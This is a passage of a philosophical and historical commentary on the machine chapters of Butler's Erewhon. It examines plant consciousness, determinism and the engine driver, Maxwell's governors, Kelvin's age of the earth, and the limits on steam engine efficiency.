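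Atmore's reading fits 1872 better, because Butler was then telling Darwin that the theory was absurd. Butler's beliefs in 1880 are weak evidence of what he meant eight years earlier, and he admitted that he had not at first fully known what he was trying to say. He also said that he did not seriously believe the argument of *Life and Habit* when he began to write it. He may well have begun the potato passage as a joke and then come to believe it. Still, "plainly" is too strong, because nothing in the passage marks the conclusion as ridiculous, and the philosopher goes on to use it as one half of his either/or argument.

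The later books also support the argument about the potato less than they seem to. *Life and Habit* opens with habits such as piano playing, where a practised pianist can play a fugue while holding a conversation, without being conscious of attending to each note. Butler concluded that consciousness goes with novelty and doubt, and disappears when knowledge is perfect. But the philosopher says that the potato knows "perfectly well" what it wants, so by Butler's later theory it would have knowledge and purpose without being conscious of either. And if every atom feels, a stone feels too, so the potato's clever behaviour is not what shows that the potato feels.

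On both readings, if purposeful action is the mark of consciousness, then potatoes are conscious. A literal reader accepts that mark and concludes that potatoes are conscious, but it is equally valid to conclude, as Atmore's reader does, that purposeful action is not the mark of consciousness because potatoes are not conscious.

Much of the argument here depends on what "purposeful" means. It may mean only that an action serves some end, or that the agent acts because it has that end in view. A float valve shuts off the water when a cistern is full, which keeps the floor dry, but nobody thinks the valve has that end in view. The potato's growth is purposeful in at least the first sense. Atmore mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who would treat the potato as an "intentional system", meaning that people can usefully describe it as having a problem and solving it. Atmore adds that it is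 not a problem *for* the potato. People can use that description to predict where the shoots will grow, but it leaves open whether the potato feels anything.

### The dispute over plant consciousness

Some botanists seriously argue that plants such as the potato are conscious. *Plant cognition after Darwin* (Pecere, 2026) traces the argument from *The Power of Movement in Plants* (1880), where Charles and Francis Darwin compared the tip of a root to the brain of a lower animal, though they also pointed out that plants have no nerves. In 2006 a group of researchers proposed a field of "plant neurobiology", and some of its supporters later claimed that plants are conscious.

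Lincoln Taiz and colleagues argued against the claim in 2019. They said that control in a plant is spread throughout its body, not concentrated in the root tip, so the whole plant would have to count as the brain, and the comparison would then explain nothing. They also thought it extremely unlikely that plants are conscious, because plants have nothing close in complexity to the simplest brain that the researchers believed could support consciousness. Paco Calvo and Anthony Trewavas replied in 2020 that this reasoning was circular.

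The charge would be fair if Taiz and colleagues had simply defined consciousness as something brains do. But injuries and drugs that affect the brain can remove consciousness, which is independent evidence that animal consciousness depends on the brain. The lack of a brain is therefore a reason to doubt that an organism is conscious. The reason is weaker for an organism as unlike an animal as a potato, because nobody has been able to check whether something other than a brain could support consciousness.

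*Debunking a myth* separates intelligence from consciousness and examines twelve claims for plant consciousness. One claim, that plants are conscious because they sense changes, pursue goals and make decisions, is close to the philosopher's. *Plant emotion revisited* (2026) summarises Jon Mallatt and colleagues' reply that all organisms show goal-directed behaviour, as do unconscious processes, so adaptive responses alone prove nothing about consciousness. This seems right, and it applies to both the fly-eating plant and the potato.

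Supporters have looked for behaviour that is harder to explain away. Monica Gagliano and colleagues grew pea shoots in a Y-shaped maze of pipes, where a fan signalled which side light would come from. About two-thirds of the shoots later grew towards the side the fan indicated, which the researchers interpreted as the kind of learning Pavlov found in dogs. When Kasey Markel repeated the experiment, 50% did so, the rate expected by chance. Gagliano's team replied that his set-up was different, and Pecere reports that other researchers are still working on how to replicate the experiment. Even a clear positive result might show only that peas can form associations, which people can sometimes do without noticing.

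Another piece of evidence is that anaesthetics stop some plants from responding, much as they put people to sleep. Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020), in *Anesthetics and plants*, object that these drugs disturb many processes in almost every organism. One result in an animal with a complex brain is loss of consciousness, but a plant that stops moving may have lost only the ability to move.

Other papers argue that plants are conscious by using theories of consciousness instead of behaviour. *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* (2021) places conscious activity in the meristems, the growing tips, and cites early experiments on electrical signals that travel through plant tissue at 12 to 40 centimetres a second. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* (2025) proposes measuring how a system's parts work together over time and calling the system conscious if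 the result is above some threshold. But researchers would have to set that threshold using creatures they already believe to be conscious, which are all animals, so the old disagreement would return.

The dispute is partly about words, and Nick (2021), in *Intelligence without neurons*, suspects that ambiguous terms contribute a good deal to it. *Plant emotion revisited*, for example, attributes emotions to plants but holds that plants need not be aware of them. Someone could accept that and still agree with Taiz that plants feel nothing.

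Pecere thinks the evidence still leaves the two sides roughly balanced, as in Darwin's day, but the sceptics have the better case on whether the flytrap's behaviour *requires* consciousness. Whether the plant has any feeling at all is a harder question. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Pecere quotes, warns against concluding that a creature has no experience because it does only things that people can do unconsciously. The people in experiments on unconscious behaviour were all conscious at the time, so the experiments cannot show what a creature is like when everything in it happens unconsciously. He sets plants apart for other reasons. Their signals lack the speed and precision of nerves, and a plant is partly a community of shoots, so it is unclear who would be having the experience.

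### The oyster and the missing line

The philosopher says that people find it hard to sympathise with a potato or an oyster because neither makes a noise when it is boiled or opened. Noise moves people more than anything else, he says, because they make so much of it about their own sufferings. They therefore call silent things emotionless. He grants that this is true as far as mankind is concerned, "but mankind is not everybody".

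The philosopher is right that silence does not rule out pain, since a creature without the organs for screaming cannot scream, whatever it feels. But silence is not evidence of pain either. He also does not mention that an oyster has nerve cells, gathered into clusters called ganglia, while a potato has none. Anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on nerves therefore has a reason to think an oyster might be conscious, and that reason does not apply to a potato.

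He uses such cases to make the boundary of consciousness look impossible to find. Earlier in the chapter he asked where consciousness begins and ends, and "Who can draw any line?" The reasoning resembles an ancient puzzle, the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap.
2. Taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.
3. So, after 9,999 removals, a single grain is still a heap.

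The first statement is true and the last is false, so something is wrong with the second, although no particular removal seems to destroy the heap. Some philosophers hold that a heap stops being one at an exact number of grains, which nobody can know. Others hold that there are many acceptable places to draw the line, and that a statement is true if it holds for all of them. Still others say that truth comes in degrees. If "this is a heap" is wholly true of 10,000 grains and wholly false of one, each removal lowers its degree of truth by about 1/9,999 on average. Every step is then very nearly right, but the small errors add up to a large one.

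On all three accounts, ten thousand grains make a heap and one grain does not. Clear cases remain clear even when the boundary between them is blurred.

The philosopher could also apply the same reasoning in reverse, beginning with the lifeless cinder, pointing out that no small change ever made an unconscious thing conscious, and concluding that he himself was unconscious. Because the argument works equally well in both directions, it does not help decide whether the vapour-engine is conscious.

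Consciousness may have a sharp boundary. James's remark that a faint feeling is still a feeling suggests that a creature either feels something or feels nothing. If so, the philosopher has shown only that people do not know where the boundary is.

The vapour-engine poses a further problem for the argument because it is outside the line of descent that connects people, apes, molluscs and the first cells by small steps. The "Book of the Machines" says that machinery is linked with animal life in an infinite variety of ways, but a saddle is linked with a horse and has none of its sensations. Allen admires Butler's sense that it is futile to separate machines from life categorically, and quotes the treatise's claim that a man and a machine differ in degree rather than kind. That may be true, but a difference of degree can still be enormous.

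### Levers and eyes

Someone may object that the potato's action is only chemical and mechanical, caused by light and heat. The philosopher responds by asking whether every sensation is also "chemical and mechanical". He suggests that even the most spiritual things may be disturbances in "an infinite series of levers", ranging from those too small to see under a microscope to the human arm and its tools. He also wonders whether there is "a molecular action of thought", and whether we should ask what levers a man is made of instead of what his temperament is.

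Respected scientists were making similar claims. Pecere quotes Huxley, who wrote in 1869 that thoughts are the expression of molecular changes in living matter. The German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond agreed that the mind had evolved and depended on the body, but he argued in 1872 that nobody would ever explain even the simplest sensation by its material conditions.

The philosopher's reply holds despite du Bois-Reymond's doubt. It assumes only that human bodies work chemically and mechanically and that people have sensations, so being mechanical does not rule out sensation. Anyone who denies that an engine could be conscious because "it is only a machine" has to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to people.

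Even if every sensation is mechanical, it does not follow that every mechanism has sensations, just as "all whales are animals" does not imply that all animals are whales. Atmore restates the argument as a claim that a machine could be conscious in principle, since consciousness organises sensations and sensations are physical operations. He identifies this with "Strong AI", the view that a suitable machine would really have a mind. That conclusion is reasonable if some arrangement of physical parts is enough for consciousness, but it leaves open which arrangement that would be.

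In a related comparison at the start of the treatise's second chapter, the philosopher asks what a man's eye is but a machine for a little creature in his brain to look through, and he calls the telescope a "seeing-engine" that a man adds to himself. The comparison is fair as far as optics goes, since glass and living lenses bend light in the same way. It shows that seeing depends partly on an instrument.

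But if seeing requires a little creature behind the eye, that creature presumably needs an eye of its own, with a smaller creature behind it, and so on without end. The creature also conflicts with the suggestion that sensation is nothing but levers, which would leave nobody behind the eye. If seeing does require such an occupant, an engine with the finest lenses would see nothing without one, yet the philosopher has found none in it.

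### The whistle

His best evidence from machines themselves is a railway whistle. One engine calls to another "in a shrill accent of alarm", and the other at once backs away. He concedes that the call works only because the second driver hears it. But he argues that it must once have seemed improbable that machines would ever make their wants known by sound at all. He asks whether a day may come when they need no human ears, and when their language has grown from an animal's cry into "a speech as intricate as our own".

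The "Book of the Machines" mentions the second driver's ears but not the first driver's hand. The first driver saw the danger and pulled the cord, so the alarm was his. The two drivers are communicating through their engines, as two people might through drums.

The prediction that machines would one day respond to each other's signals without human ears was a good one. In 1872 the American inventor William Robinson patented a track circuit, in which a train's wheels connect the two rails electrically and set a signal behind it to danger. Later railways added devices that automatically brake a train that passes such a signal. One train can now stop another without anyone hearing a warning, but few people would say that either train feels alarm.

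Atmore thinks the whistle implies the principle that anything able to communicate is conscious. He supports it by noting that consciousness seems to involve talking to oneself, and asks how machines that set up their own systems of communication would differ significantly from their makers. The track circuit suggests one answer, because it passes on information that matters to the second train by closing a switch, and would do the same if neither train felt anything. Atmore's principle therefore fails for signals in general, though it may hold for talk about one's own experiences.

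### An engine built to behave as it does

Many steam boilers had a low-water alarm. When the water fell too far, a float dropped and opened a valve, which let steam blow a whistle. Someone using the philosopher's language might say that the engine was crying out with thirst.

By Bayes's theorem, the whistle would be evidence of thirst only if a thirsty engine were more likely to blow it than an engine that felt nothing. But the engineer fitted the float so that the whistle would blow whenever the water was low, whether or not the engine felt anything. Hearing it should therefore not change the listener's opinion about whether the engine is thirsty.

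A dog's whine is better evidence of suffering than an engine's whistle. Nobody designed the whine to sound like suffering, and the dog has nerves and a brain much like those that go with pain in people, so its behaviour and its anatomy support each other as evidence. The whistle only sounds like suffering, and the engine's builder can explain why it does.

Something built or bred for a purpose may still have a mind. Shepherds have bred sheepdogs for generations to behave as they do, and sheepdogs are presumably conscious. A maker's intention can explain a behaviour, so that the behaviour is no longer evidence of consciousness, but the intention is not evidence against consciousness.

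The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that a program trained on human writing can reproduce the words people use for their feelings whether or not it has any feelings itself. A machine's talk of pain would be stronger evidence of consciousness if the machine had not been given such words to copy. An ability that nobody had designed would also be stronger evidence, if there were good reason to think that only conscious beings could have it. Researchers do not yet agree on any such ability.

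At the end of the chapter, the philosopher wonders whether the glory of machines might be that they have no language, since silence makes people agreeable to their fellow-creatures. Such a machine, like the oyster, would make no sound from which people could infer feeling. Leaving out an engine's whistle would make it quieter but would not show whether it feels thirst.

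## Whether regular action rules out a mind

Some people argue that an engine has no mind, because it can do only what its construction makes it do. The philosopher in Butler's *Erewhon* takes up this objection in the last of the machine chapters. People tell him that the vapour-engine may have a strength of its own but surely has no will of its own. He later puts their point more sharply. An engine on rails, with steam up and its machinery in full play, cannot help going, whereas its driver can stop it whenever he pleases. So the driver seems to have free will and the engine none.

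To conclude that the engine has no mind, the objector must also assume that whatever has a mind has free will. The philosopher does not challenge this assumption, but he denies that the driver has free will. He says that nothing in this world or beyond it has a will of its own except "the Unknown and Unknowable".

### The two cowards

His reply runs as follows:

1. A person is the "resultant" of all the forces that have acted on him, before his birth and since. (In mechanics, the resultant of several forces is the single force that would have the same effect.)
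2. What he does at any moment depends only on his constitution and on those forces. People deny this because they know only some of the forces, and they put the rest down to luck.
3. The past fixed the present, the present fixes the future, and nobody can change the past.
4. Human conduct is therefore as regular as a machine's.
5. So the regularity of machines is "no proof of the absence of vitality".

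This is determinism, the view that past events determine everything that happens, including human choices. The philosopher accepts it fully. He says that even the most daring flight of imagination had to happen when it did, just as a dead leaf has to fall when the wind shakes it from the tree.

Some of the philosopher's friends accept that the same causes always have the same effects in lifeless matter, but only partly accept it for people. They say that fire always sets dry shavings ablaze, but a coward does not always run from something terrifying. The philosopher asks them to imagine two identical cowards who meet identical terrors in the same way. He thinks few people would expect them to run differently, even if the two events were a thousand years apart. He argues that real cowards seem less regular than fire only because no two are exactly alike, and the smallest difference may change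 the result.

The example illustrates what determinists believe, but it cannot show that they are right. Nobody could carry out the test, and a believer in free will would deny that matching cowards must behave alike. The philosopher offers better evidence when he remarks that people grow surer with age of what a given sort of person will do, which suggests that conduct follows patterns. But a gambler who watches a loaded die for long enough also grows surer that it will favour the six, and he can do so without knowing whether anything fixes each throw.

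The philosopher adds that nobody would plough or sow without believing in a fixed future. Yet farmers plough every year without knowing whether it will rain. They need the future to be fairly predictable, but could manage well if a small part of it were not fixed.

Much of this was old by 1872. In *A philosophical essay on probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant. If it could also do the calculations, it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace made no exception for the will. If two situations were exactly alike and the will acted in only one of them, he wrote, its choice would be an effect without a cause. This is almost the case of the two cowards, but Laplace states more clearly the principle he relies on, that nothing happens without a cause that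 produces it. He cited astronomy as a precedent, since people had taken comets for signs of heaven's anger until Edmond Halley recognised that one of them kept coming back. But success with comets does not prove that the principle holds for choices.

Physics has since made the principle less secure. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, two identical radioactive atoms can decay at different times without any hidden difference between them, so perfectly similar cowards might behave differently. This does little to support the objection, because random events in atoms are not choices, and the engine is made of atoms too.

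James Clerk Maxwell, in his *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* (1873), found a different weakness. He agreed that the same causes have the same effects, but thought this of little use because the same causes never recur. People rely instead on *similar* causes having similar effects, which fails when a system is unstable, as when frost has loosened a rock and left it balanced on a mountainside. Atmore credits Maxwell with the view that someone could in principle predict the future almost with certainty although nothing had determined it. Maxwell's position in this essay is closer to the opposite, since instability can prevent prediction even if everything is determined. He also thought that higher beings have more of these unstable points. If so, a driver is harder to predict than an engine, which engineers have worked to make stable, but the engine's predictability does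 not show that it has no mind.

### What moves the driver

The philosopher then returns to the railway. The driver can stop the train whenever he wants, but he can want to only where others have arranged it or an obstruction forces him. His employers know how strong the influences on him must be, just as they know how much coal and water the engine needs. The influences are also of the same kind, since he needs food and warmth. He will stop driving if his employers withhold them, just as an underfed engine will stop working. Drivers hardly ever stop a train on a whim, and if one did, it would only mean that somebody had misjudged the influences or the man.

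That last step makes the theory impossible to test, because a driver's obedience confirms it and any disobedience is put down to an influence that nobody knew about.

The comparison of wages with fuel is clever, but wages drive a man before he receives them, because he expects them, whereas coal drives an engine only by burning in it. A driver will also stop at a signal set to danger by mistake, because he believes there is something on the line. Atmore points out that a company can repair a failed engine and return it to service, but a driver who misbehaves loses his livelihood and may go to prison. Even a determinist can defend that distinction, since the threat of prison may change a driver's behaviour but cannot change a boiler's.

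Compatibilists hold that a choice can be both determined and free. T. H. Huxley gave a simple version of this view in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). He argued that a greyhound chasing a hare is free because nothing prevents it from doing what it wants, as a leash would. It is free even though light from the hare, acting on its eyes and brain, caused both the desire and the chase. Huxley thought the same of people, whom he called "conscious automata".

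On the compatibilist account, a driver who stops because he wants to avoid a collision stops freely. He does not stop freely if someone forces his arm to the brake. The engine is neither free nor unfree, because it has no wants. So a compatibilist can fully accept the philosopher's determinism and still say that the driver has a will of his own and the engine does not.

Huxley's version is odd because he compared consciousness to a steam-whistle, which has no effect on the engine. If the comparison is right, the dog's desire does not cause the chase. Many compatibilists would say that the chase is free only if the desire does cause it.

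Butler did not want determinism to excuse anyone. In the preface to the second edition he complained that some readers thought he had denied people's responsibility for their actions, and he called anyone who does so "an enemy who deserves no quarter". The philosopher likewise thinks a fixed future supports morality, because people try their hardest only when they are certain slackness will count against them.

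Compatibilism restores the difference between driver and engine, but it does not give the objector a quick proof that the engine is mindless. If he says that the engine has no will because it has no wants, he assumes much of what he set out to show. He would need evidence that it has no wants, such as the fact that promises and false signals do not affect it. That is good evidence about the vapour-engine, but it would not apply to a machine that responded to promises.

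### What the reply achieves

The philosopher removes a supposed difference between the driver and the engine by arguing that the driver acts as regularly as the engine does, without claiming anything new about the engine. If people act as regularly as machines and also have minds, they are a counterexample to the claim that regular action rules out a mind. He hardly needs determinism for this. A driver who has stopped at every danger signal for thirty years has acted regularly in that respect, and he has been conscious each time. The philosopher needs determinism only to answer someone who says that the driver *could* have run past the signal, whereas the engine could not have done anything else.

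R. H. Hutton believed firmly in free will, but he could imagine a mind without it. Huxley had said that he would gladly become a sort of clock, wound up every morning, if he would then always think what is true and do what is right. In *Professor Huxley as a Machine* (1870), Hutton replied that the idea of a clockwork Huxley was self-contradictory, and that giving up the freedom to do wrong means giving up freedom altogether. He compared a man without that freedom to a "conscious locomotive" that knew it would go on generating momentum as long as the stoker attended to the fire.

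None of this is evidence that engines are alive or conscious. A river also follows fixed laws, and the same reply could be made if someone objected that this rules out a mind in the river. Huxley did claim that some things he regarded as machines were conscious, and he shows what more the philosopher would need. He discussed a French ex-sergeant with a brain injury who fell into an abnormal state for 15 to 30 hours at a time and did not react to pins or electric shocks. In this state the man wrote a letter recommending himself for a medal. As he wrote, someone pulled away the sheets one after another, and each time he continued on the sheet below. Finally, he went through the motions of correcting the whole letter on a nearly blank page. Huxley thought nobody could prove whether the man was conscious at the time.

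He nevertheless concluded that animals are conscious. He argued that consciousness was unlikely to have appeared suddenly in human beings, and that animals have a less developed form of the part of the brain on which it seems to depend. The philosopher cannot point to anything comparable in an engine.

### The difference he calls temporary

After comparing the driver with the engine, the philosopher admits only one difference between them. He says the driver "is conscious about his wants", whereas an engine shows no awareness of its wants, unless stopping work counts as a sign. He considers this difference temporary and says he has already dealt with it.

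But this difference is what is in dispute. Anyone who asks whether an engine could have a mind wants to know whether it could be conscious, and the comparison with the driver does not help answer that. He argued earlier that consciousness might arise again and that sensation may be a matter of levers. From these arguments he can conclude only that the difference *may* be temporary.

The word "wants" makes the gap look smaller, because in Victorian English a want could be a lack as well as a desire. An engine with an empty tender wants coal in the sense that it lacks coal, and so does a cold grate. The driver who lacks his dinner also feels hungry. An engine without coal gives no sign of anything beyond the lack, so saying that it "wants" coal doesn't show that it has a desire it could suddenly notice, as a busy man notices that he is hungry.

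Atmore thinks the philosopher contradicts himself about machines that refuse to work. In the previous chapter the philosopher says that machines serve people only on their own terms. When people break those terms, the machines "jib", as a stubborn horse does, and either smash themselves and everyone within reach or "turn churlish and refuse to work at all". Atmore takes this to mean that machines, like people, can choose to act against their own interests, which would conflict with the philosopher's claim that nothing has a will of its own.

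The contradiction depends on reading "refuse" as a free choice. The philosopher never says that the engine could have done otherwise, and he uses the passage to show how people suffer when they neglect their machines. He uses similar language in the determinist chapter, where an obstruction can force the driver "to please" to stop. A horse that jibs also has causes for doing so, perhaps a sore shoulder. Atmore is right to distrust the wording, though, because "churlish" suggests a grudge, and the philosopher gives no reason to think an engine can bear one. Atmore also sees a joke here, since an engine that breaks down shares one of the most human frailties and is more irritating than frightening.

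### The oyster and the governor

The philosopher concedes that a machine, though superhumanly strong and accurate in its own sphere, "shows badly in a dilemma", and that when something disturbs it, it may go from bad to worse like a raging lunatic. He replies that machines are still in their infancy. He adds that an oyster is adapted only for as many emergencies as are likely to happen to it, and that the same is true of machines and of man.

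The oyster is a fair counterexample to the idea that a thing with only a few fixed responses cannot be alive. The philosopher's claim about man is much weaker. Nothing in human ancestry prepared anyone for a runaway train, yet a driver who has never faced one can think of something to try. The philosopher guesses that people suffer as many casualties from lack of adaptability as machines do, but he has not counted either, and counting casualties would leave out the new emergencies that people survive.

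He thinks machines are catching up, and lists the self-regulating devices on the vapour-engine. Two of his examples, the heavy fly-wheel that smooths the engine's motion and the buffers on railway carriages, only absorb shocks, as a cushion does. The governor is more interesting because it responds to what the engine is doing.

In James Watt's governor, the engine turns an upright spindle from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and rods connected to the arms partly close the steam valve. Less steam gets through, so the engine slows. When the engine runs too slowly, the balls drop and the valve opens.

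Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), worked out a mathematical theory of such devices. He distinguished moderators, which only reduce a disturbance, from governors in the strict sense. Let V be the normal speed, v the actual speed, P the driving force and R the resistance. A moderator holds the machine back with a force F(v − V), which grows with the excess speed. The machine settles where the forces balance, at

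v = V + (P − R)/F.

Suppose the normal speed is 100 turns a minute and P exceeds R by 5 units. If F is 1, the machine settles at 105, and if F is 5, it settles at 101. A stronger moderator reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Maxwell classed Watt's device as a moderator. A true governor keeps increasing the correction while the machine runs too fast and reverses this when it runs too slowly, so the governor can settle only when the speed is 100.

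Correcting harder can also make things worse. Maxwell's colleague Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor which, according to the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*, controlled a spinning coil in experiments to determine the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. As the adjustments made it act faster and faster, it began to "dance" and the main shaft jerked, because each correction overshot. Maxwell showed that the swings die away only if

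(F/M + Y/B) × (Y/B) > G/B.

Here F is the strength of the governor's response to speed, and M and B measure how hard it is to change the rotation of the machine and of the governor's moving part, respectively. G is the braking force per unit of that part's movement, and Y is the friction on the part. The condition fails when the braking is strong and there is too little friction. Maxwell's remedy was to attach the moving part to a weight hung in a thick liquid. The philosopher's picture of a machine losing its head fits this case rather well, although the governor could not have found the remedy itself.

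A governor, like the float valve in a cistern, serves a purpose without having that purpose in mind. It does resemble a creature pursuing an aim, since it brings the engine back towards one speed whether the engine is running too fast or too slowly. But if the engineer fitted the rods the wrong way round, the engine's valve would open as the balls rose, and the engine would run faster and faster until something broke. Even in people, self-regulation need not involve consciousness, because people sweat and shiver without deciding to.

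The Clerk Maxwell Foundation traces the word "governor" to the Greek for a steersman. Maxwell used the same image in 1873, when he wrote that the soul regulates and directs the body, like the steersman of a vessel, but does not power it. The philosopher could fairly reply that a governor's two iron balls do some regulating without a soul, although a steersman, unlike a governor, also knows where the ship is going.

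In a footnote to this passage, the narrator says that since returning to England he has heard that people who work with steam engines talk about them as though they were alive. They say that almost all machines have their own tricks, know their drivers and keepers, and "will play pranks upon a stranger". He means to collect examples, though he says he does not believe the Erewhonian's theory. The stories are hearsay, and a simpler explanation is that no two engines wear in quite the same way, so the regular driver has learned his engine's quirks and a stranger has not.

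## Machines change faster than animals

The philosopher says that he fears none of the machines now in use, but fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", which he calls the most alarming feature of the case. His earlier arguments showed at most that conscious machines are possible. He relies on the speed of mechanical progress to show that they are likely, or at least likely enough to justify destroying machines.

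To support this claim, he asks readers in the first machine chapter to assume that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and then to look at what machines have done in the last thousand. He says the world may last another twenty million years, and asks what machines will not become in the end. Later he looks ahead over shorter periods of twenty thousand and a hundred thousand years.

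A thousand years is 0.005% of twenty million. If the twenty million years were a single day, machines would have existed for the last 4.3 seconds, and the next hundred thousand years would take about seven minutes. The philosopher calls the higher machines creatures of "the last five minutes", which overstates their age, since five minutes on this scale would be almost 70,000 years.

These figures compare only lengths of time. To compare speeds, he also needs to measure how much machines and animals have each changed, and he doesn't. His starting date is also questionable. He has defined a machine as any device, and human ancestors were making stone tools more than 2.5 million years ago. One kind of tool, the hand-axe, then changed rather little for over a million years. Machines in his wide sense have therefore spent most of their history changing very slowly. He could reply that he means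 only complicated machines, but then he is comparing the fastest part of machine history with the whole of animal history.

### Twenty million years

The figure of twenty million years was reasonable in 1872, though physicists and geologists were arguing about how much time there had been. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the age of the earth's solid crust in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862). The ground gets warmer by about 1°F for every 50 feet of depth, so heat must be flowing out. Thomson supposed that the earth began as molten rock at a single temperature, and that once solid it cooled by conduction. The rise in temperature per foot near the surface, G, then shrinks with time t:

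G = V / √(πκt), and so t = V² / (πκG²).

V is how much hotter the molten rock was than the surface is now, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. If V is 7,000°F, G is 1/50 and κ is 400 square feet a year, t is about 98 million years. If V is 10,000°F, t is about 200 million years. Thomson knew little about how rock behaves at such temperatures, so he set wide limits of 20 million and 400 million years.

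His collaborator P. G. Tait was less cautious. In *Geological Time* (1869), Tait combined the cooling argument with arguments from the tides and the sun's heat, and allowed only ten or fifteen million years for all of geology and fossil life. On that view, conscious beings could not have existed for as long as twenty million years. Huxley thought geologists could manage with 100 to 300 million years. Geikie (1902) later put the earliest life at probably not much less than 100 million years ago. According to Scientific American's *The Age of the Earth*, nineteenth-century geologists had reached similar figures from the thickness of sediments, without realising how much of the record was missing.

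All of these estimates were far too low. The earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Thomson had treated its interior as a solid that only conducts heat, but hot rock inside the earth flows slowly and carries heat upwards, and radioactive elements supply more heat. If consciousness began a little over 500 million years ago, as Feinberg and Mallatt think, the philosopher's thousand years shrink from four seconds of the day to about a sixth of a second. That helps his case a little, because animals then seem to have changed even more slowly. His case depended little on the figure of twenty million years, which he had assumed only "for the sake of argument".

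### Engines with stomachs

His most striking example of rapid change is that many machines now consume their own food. A spade gets its power from the digger's bread and meat, and a plough from the horse's oats. Animals, he says, were once "the only stomachs of the machines" (second machine chapter, Standard Ebooks). He calls the change a great step towards machines becoming alive, or something very near it.

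The "Book of the Machines" leaves out wind and water power. Watermills had been grinding corn for about two thousand years by 1872, and English windmills for about seven hundred, so machines had worked without muscle long before steam. The steam engine was new because it burned a fuel people could carry, which let it work away from streams and on windless days.

The word "stomach" also implies too close a likeness to animals. An animal's food supplies both energy and the material from which the animal grows and repairs itself. Coal never becomes part of the boiler, and a worn cylinder stays worn until a fitter replaces it. The engine also can't find its own coal, which is why the philosopher needs an army of colliers, merchants and stokers to serve it. *Testing draft horses* describes animals as machines that feed, control, maintain and reproduce themselves, and that get more work from a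 given weight of fuel than any other motor then existing. A steam engine with a governor could partly control itself, but it was far behind animals in the other respects.

The philosopher then answers an objector who says that machines cannot be alive because people control them. He quotes an unnamed "man of science" who has demonstrated that no animal can create mechanical energy. William Thomson is a plausible candidate, because he wrote about the power of living creatures over matter in 1852. This is only a guess, since Julius Robert Mayer and Hermann von Helmholtz had already published similar ideas in Germany, and popular magazines were explaining them by the 1860s.

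The quotation is a kind of balance sheet for an animal's life:

work done + heat given off + heat from burning the matter its body has lost + heat from burning its dead body = heat from burning all its food + heat from burning its body at the start of life.

In the Standard Ebooks text, the last item is the heat from burning the body "immediately after death". That must be a slip for "birth", unless it is another of Butler's jokes. As printed, the dead body appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, so the equation does not account for the energy that a growing animal stores in its flesh.

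The philosopher argues that people cannot create energy either, yet they are alive. This is a good counterexample to the rule that a living thing must originate its own power, but it does not address the objector's complaint, which was about control. A rider decides where a horse goes without powering it, and the conservation of energy has nothing to do with that.

### Sums and watches

Earlier in the same chapter, before he discusses feeding, the philosopher gives calculation as an example. He asks whether we do not have engines that do all kinds of sums faster and more correctly than people, and claims that "our sum-engines never drop a figure".

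Such engines existed. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Darwin saw Charles Babbage demonstrate his Difference Engine at one of his London parties. Babbage never finished the full machine, but by the 1850s a French inventor, Thomas de Colmar, was selling a desktop calculator called the arithmometer. The *Gentleman's Magazine* reported in 1857 that it could multiply two eight-figure numbers in eighteen seconds, though a clerk still had to set the figures and turn the handle. The claim about never dropping a figure overstated the machines' reliability. The General Register Office in London prepared life tables with a difference engine designed by the Swedish inventors Georg and Edvard Scheutz, and William Farr, who supervised the work, complained that his staff had to watch it anxiously and keep adjusting it.

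Calculation is a better example than feeding, because people think of sums as mental work. But the example can also be used against the book's case for machine consciousness. The arithmometer multiplies with toothed wheels, and nobody believes the wheels think about numbers. If a machine can do sums without a mind, skill at sums is poor evidence of a mind.

The philosopher uses the watch to show that progress often makes things smaller, because he expects some readers to imagine future machines as bigger versions of present ones. Some early vertebrates were much bulkier than their descendants, and the watch developed from bulky clocks. He suggests that watches may one day replace clocks, which would then go extinct like the ichthyosaurs. Clocks have survived, but the example is a fair illustration of his point about size, as are early computers, which were much larger than later ones. However,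 when he admires the "intelligent play" of the watch's parts, he assumes a conclusion he hasn't argued for. "Play" here means movement, and the intelligence belongs to the watchmaker unless the philosopher has some other reason to attribute it to the watch.

### How fast the machines improved

Steam engines provide some of the best figures from the philosopher's period. From 1811 *Lean's Engine Reporter* published monthly results for the pumping engines that kept Cornish mines dry. It gave each engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water the engine raised by one foot for each bushel of coal. The average duty was around 20 million in the early 1810s, a little over 40 million by about 1830, and around 60 million in the mid-1840s. It then stopped rising and later declined.

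The engines roughly tripled their efficiency in thirty years, growing by about 3.7% a year. Someone in 1845 who extrapolated this rate far enough would have predicted an impossible engine. A 94-pound bushel of good coal contains only about a thousand million foot-pounds of energy. At 3.7% a year, the average engine would have reached that figure in another 77 years, and after that it would have been producing more energy than the coal contained.

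The practical limit was much lower. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had shown in 1824 that the work available from heat depends on the temperatures an engine runs between. With steam at 140°C and a condenser at 40°C, even a perfect engine could turn only about 24% of the heat into work. The average Cornish engine of the 1840s turned about 6% of the energy in its coal into work, and further gains were harder.

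The philosopher could correctly answer that new kinds of engine replace old ones. Modern power stations that combine gas and steam turbines convert more than 60% of their fuel's energy by running much hotter. The best of them have no piston, cylinder or beam, the parts he expected to be permanent. But the general lesson from Cornwall still applies. The share of its fuel's energy that an engine can convert has a limit that no inventor can pass, although the philosopher sees "no limits to the results of accumulated improvements".

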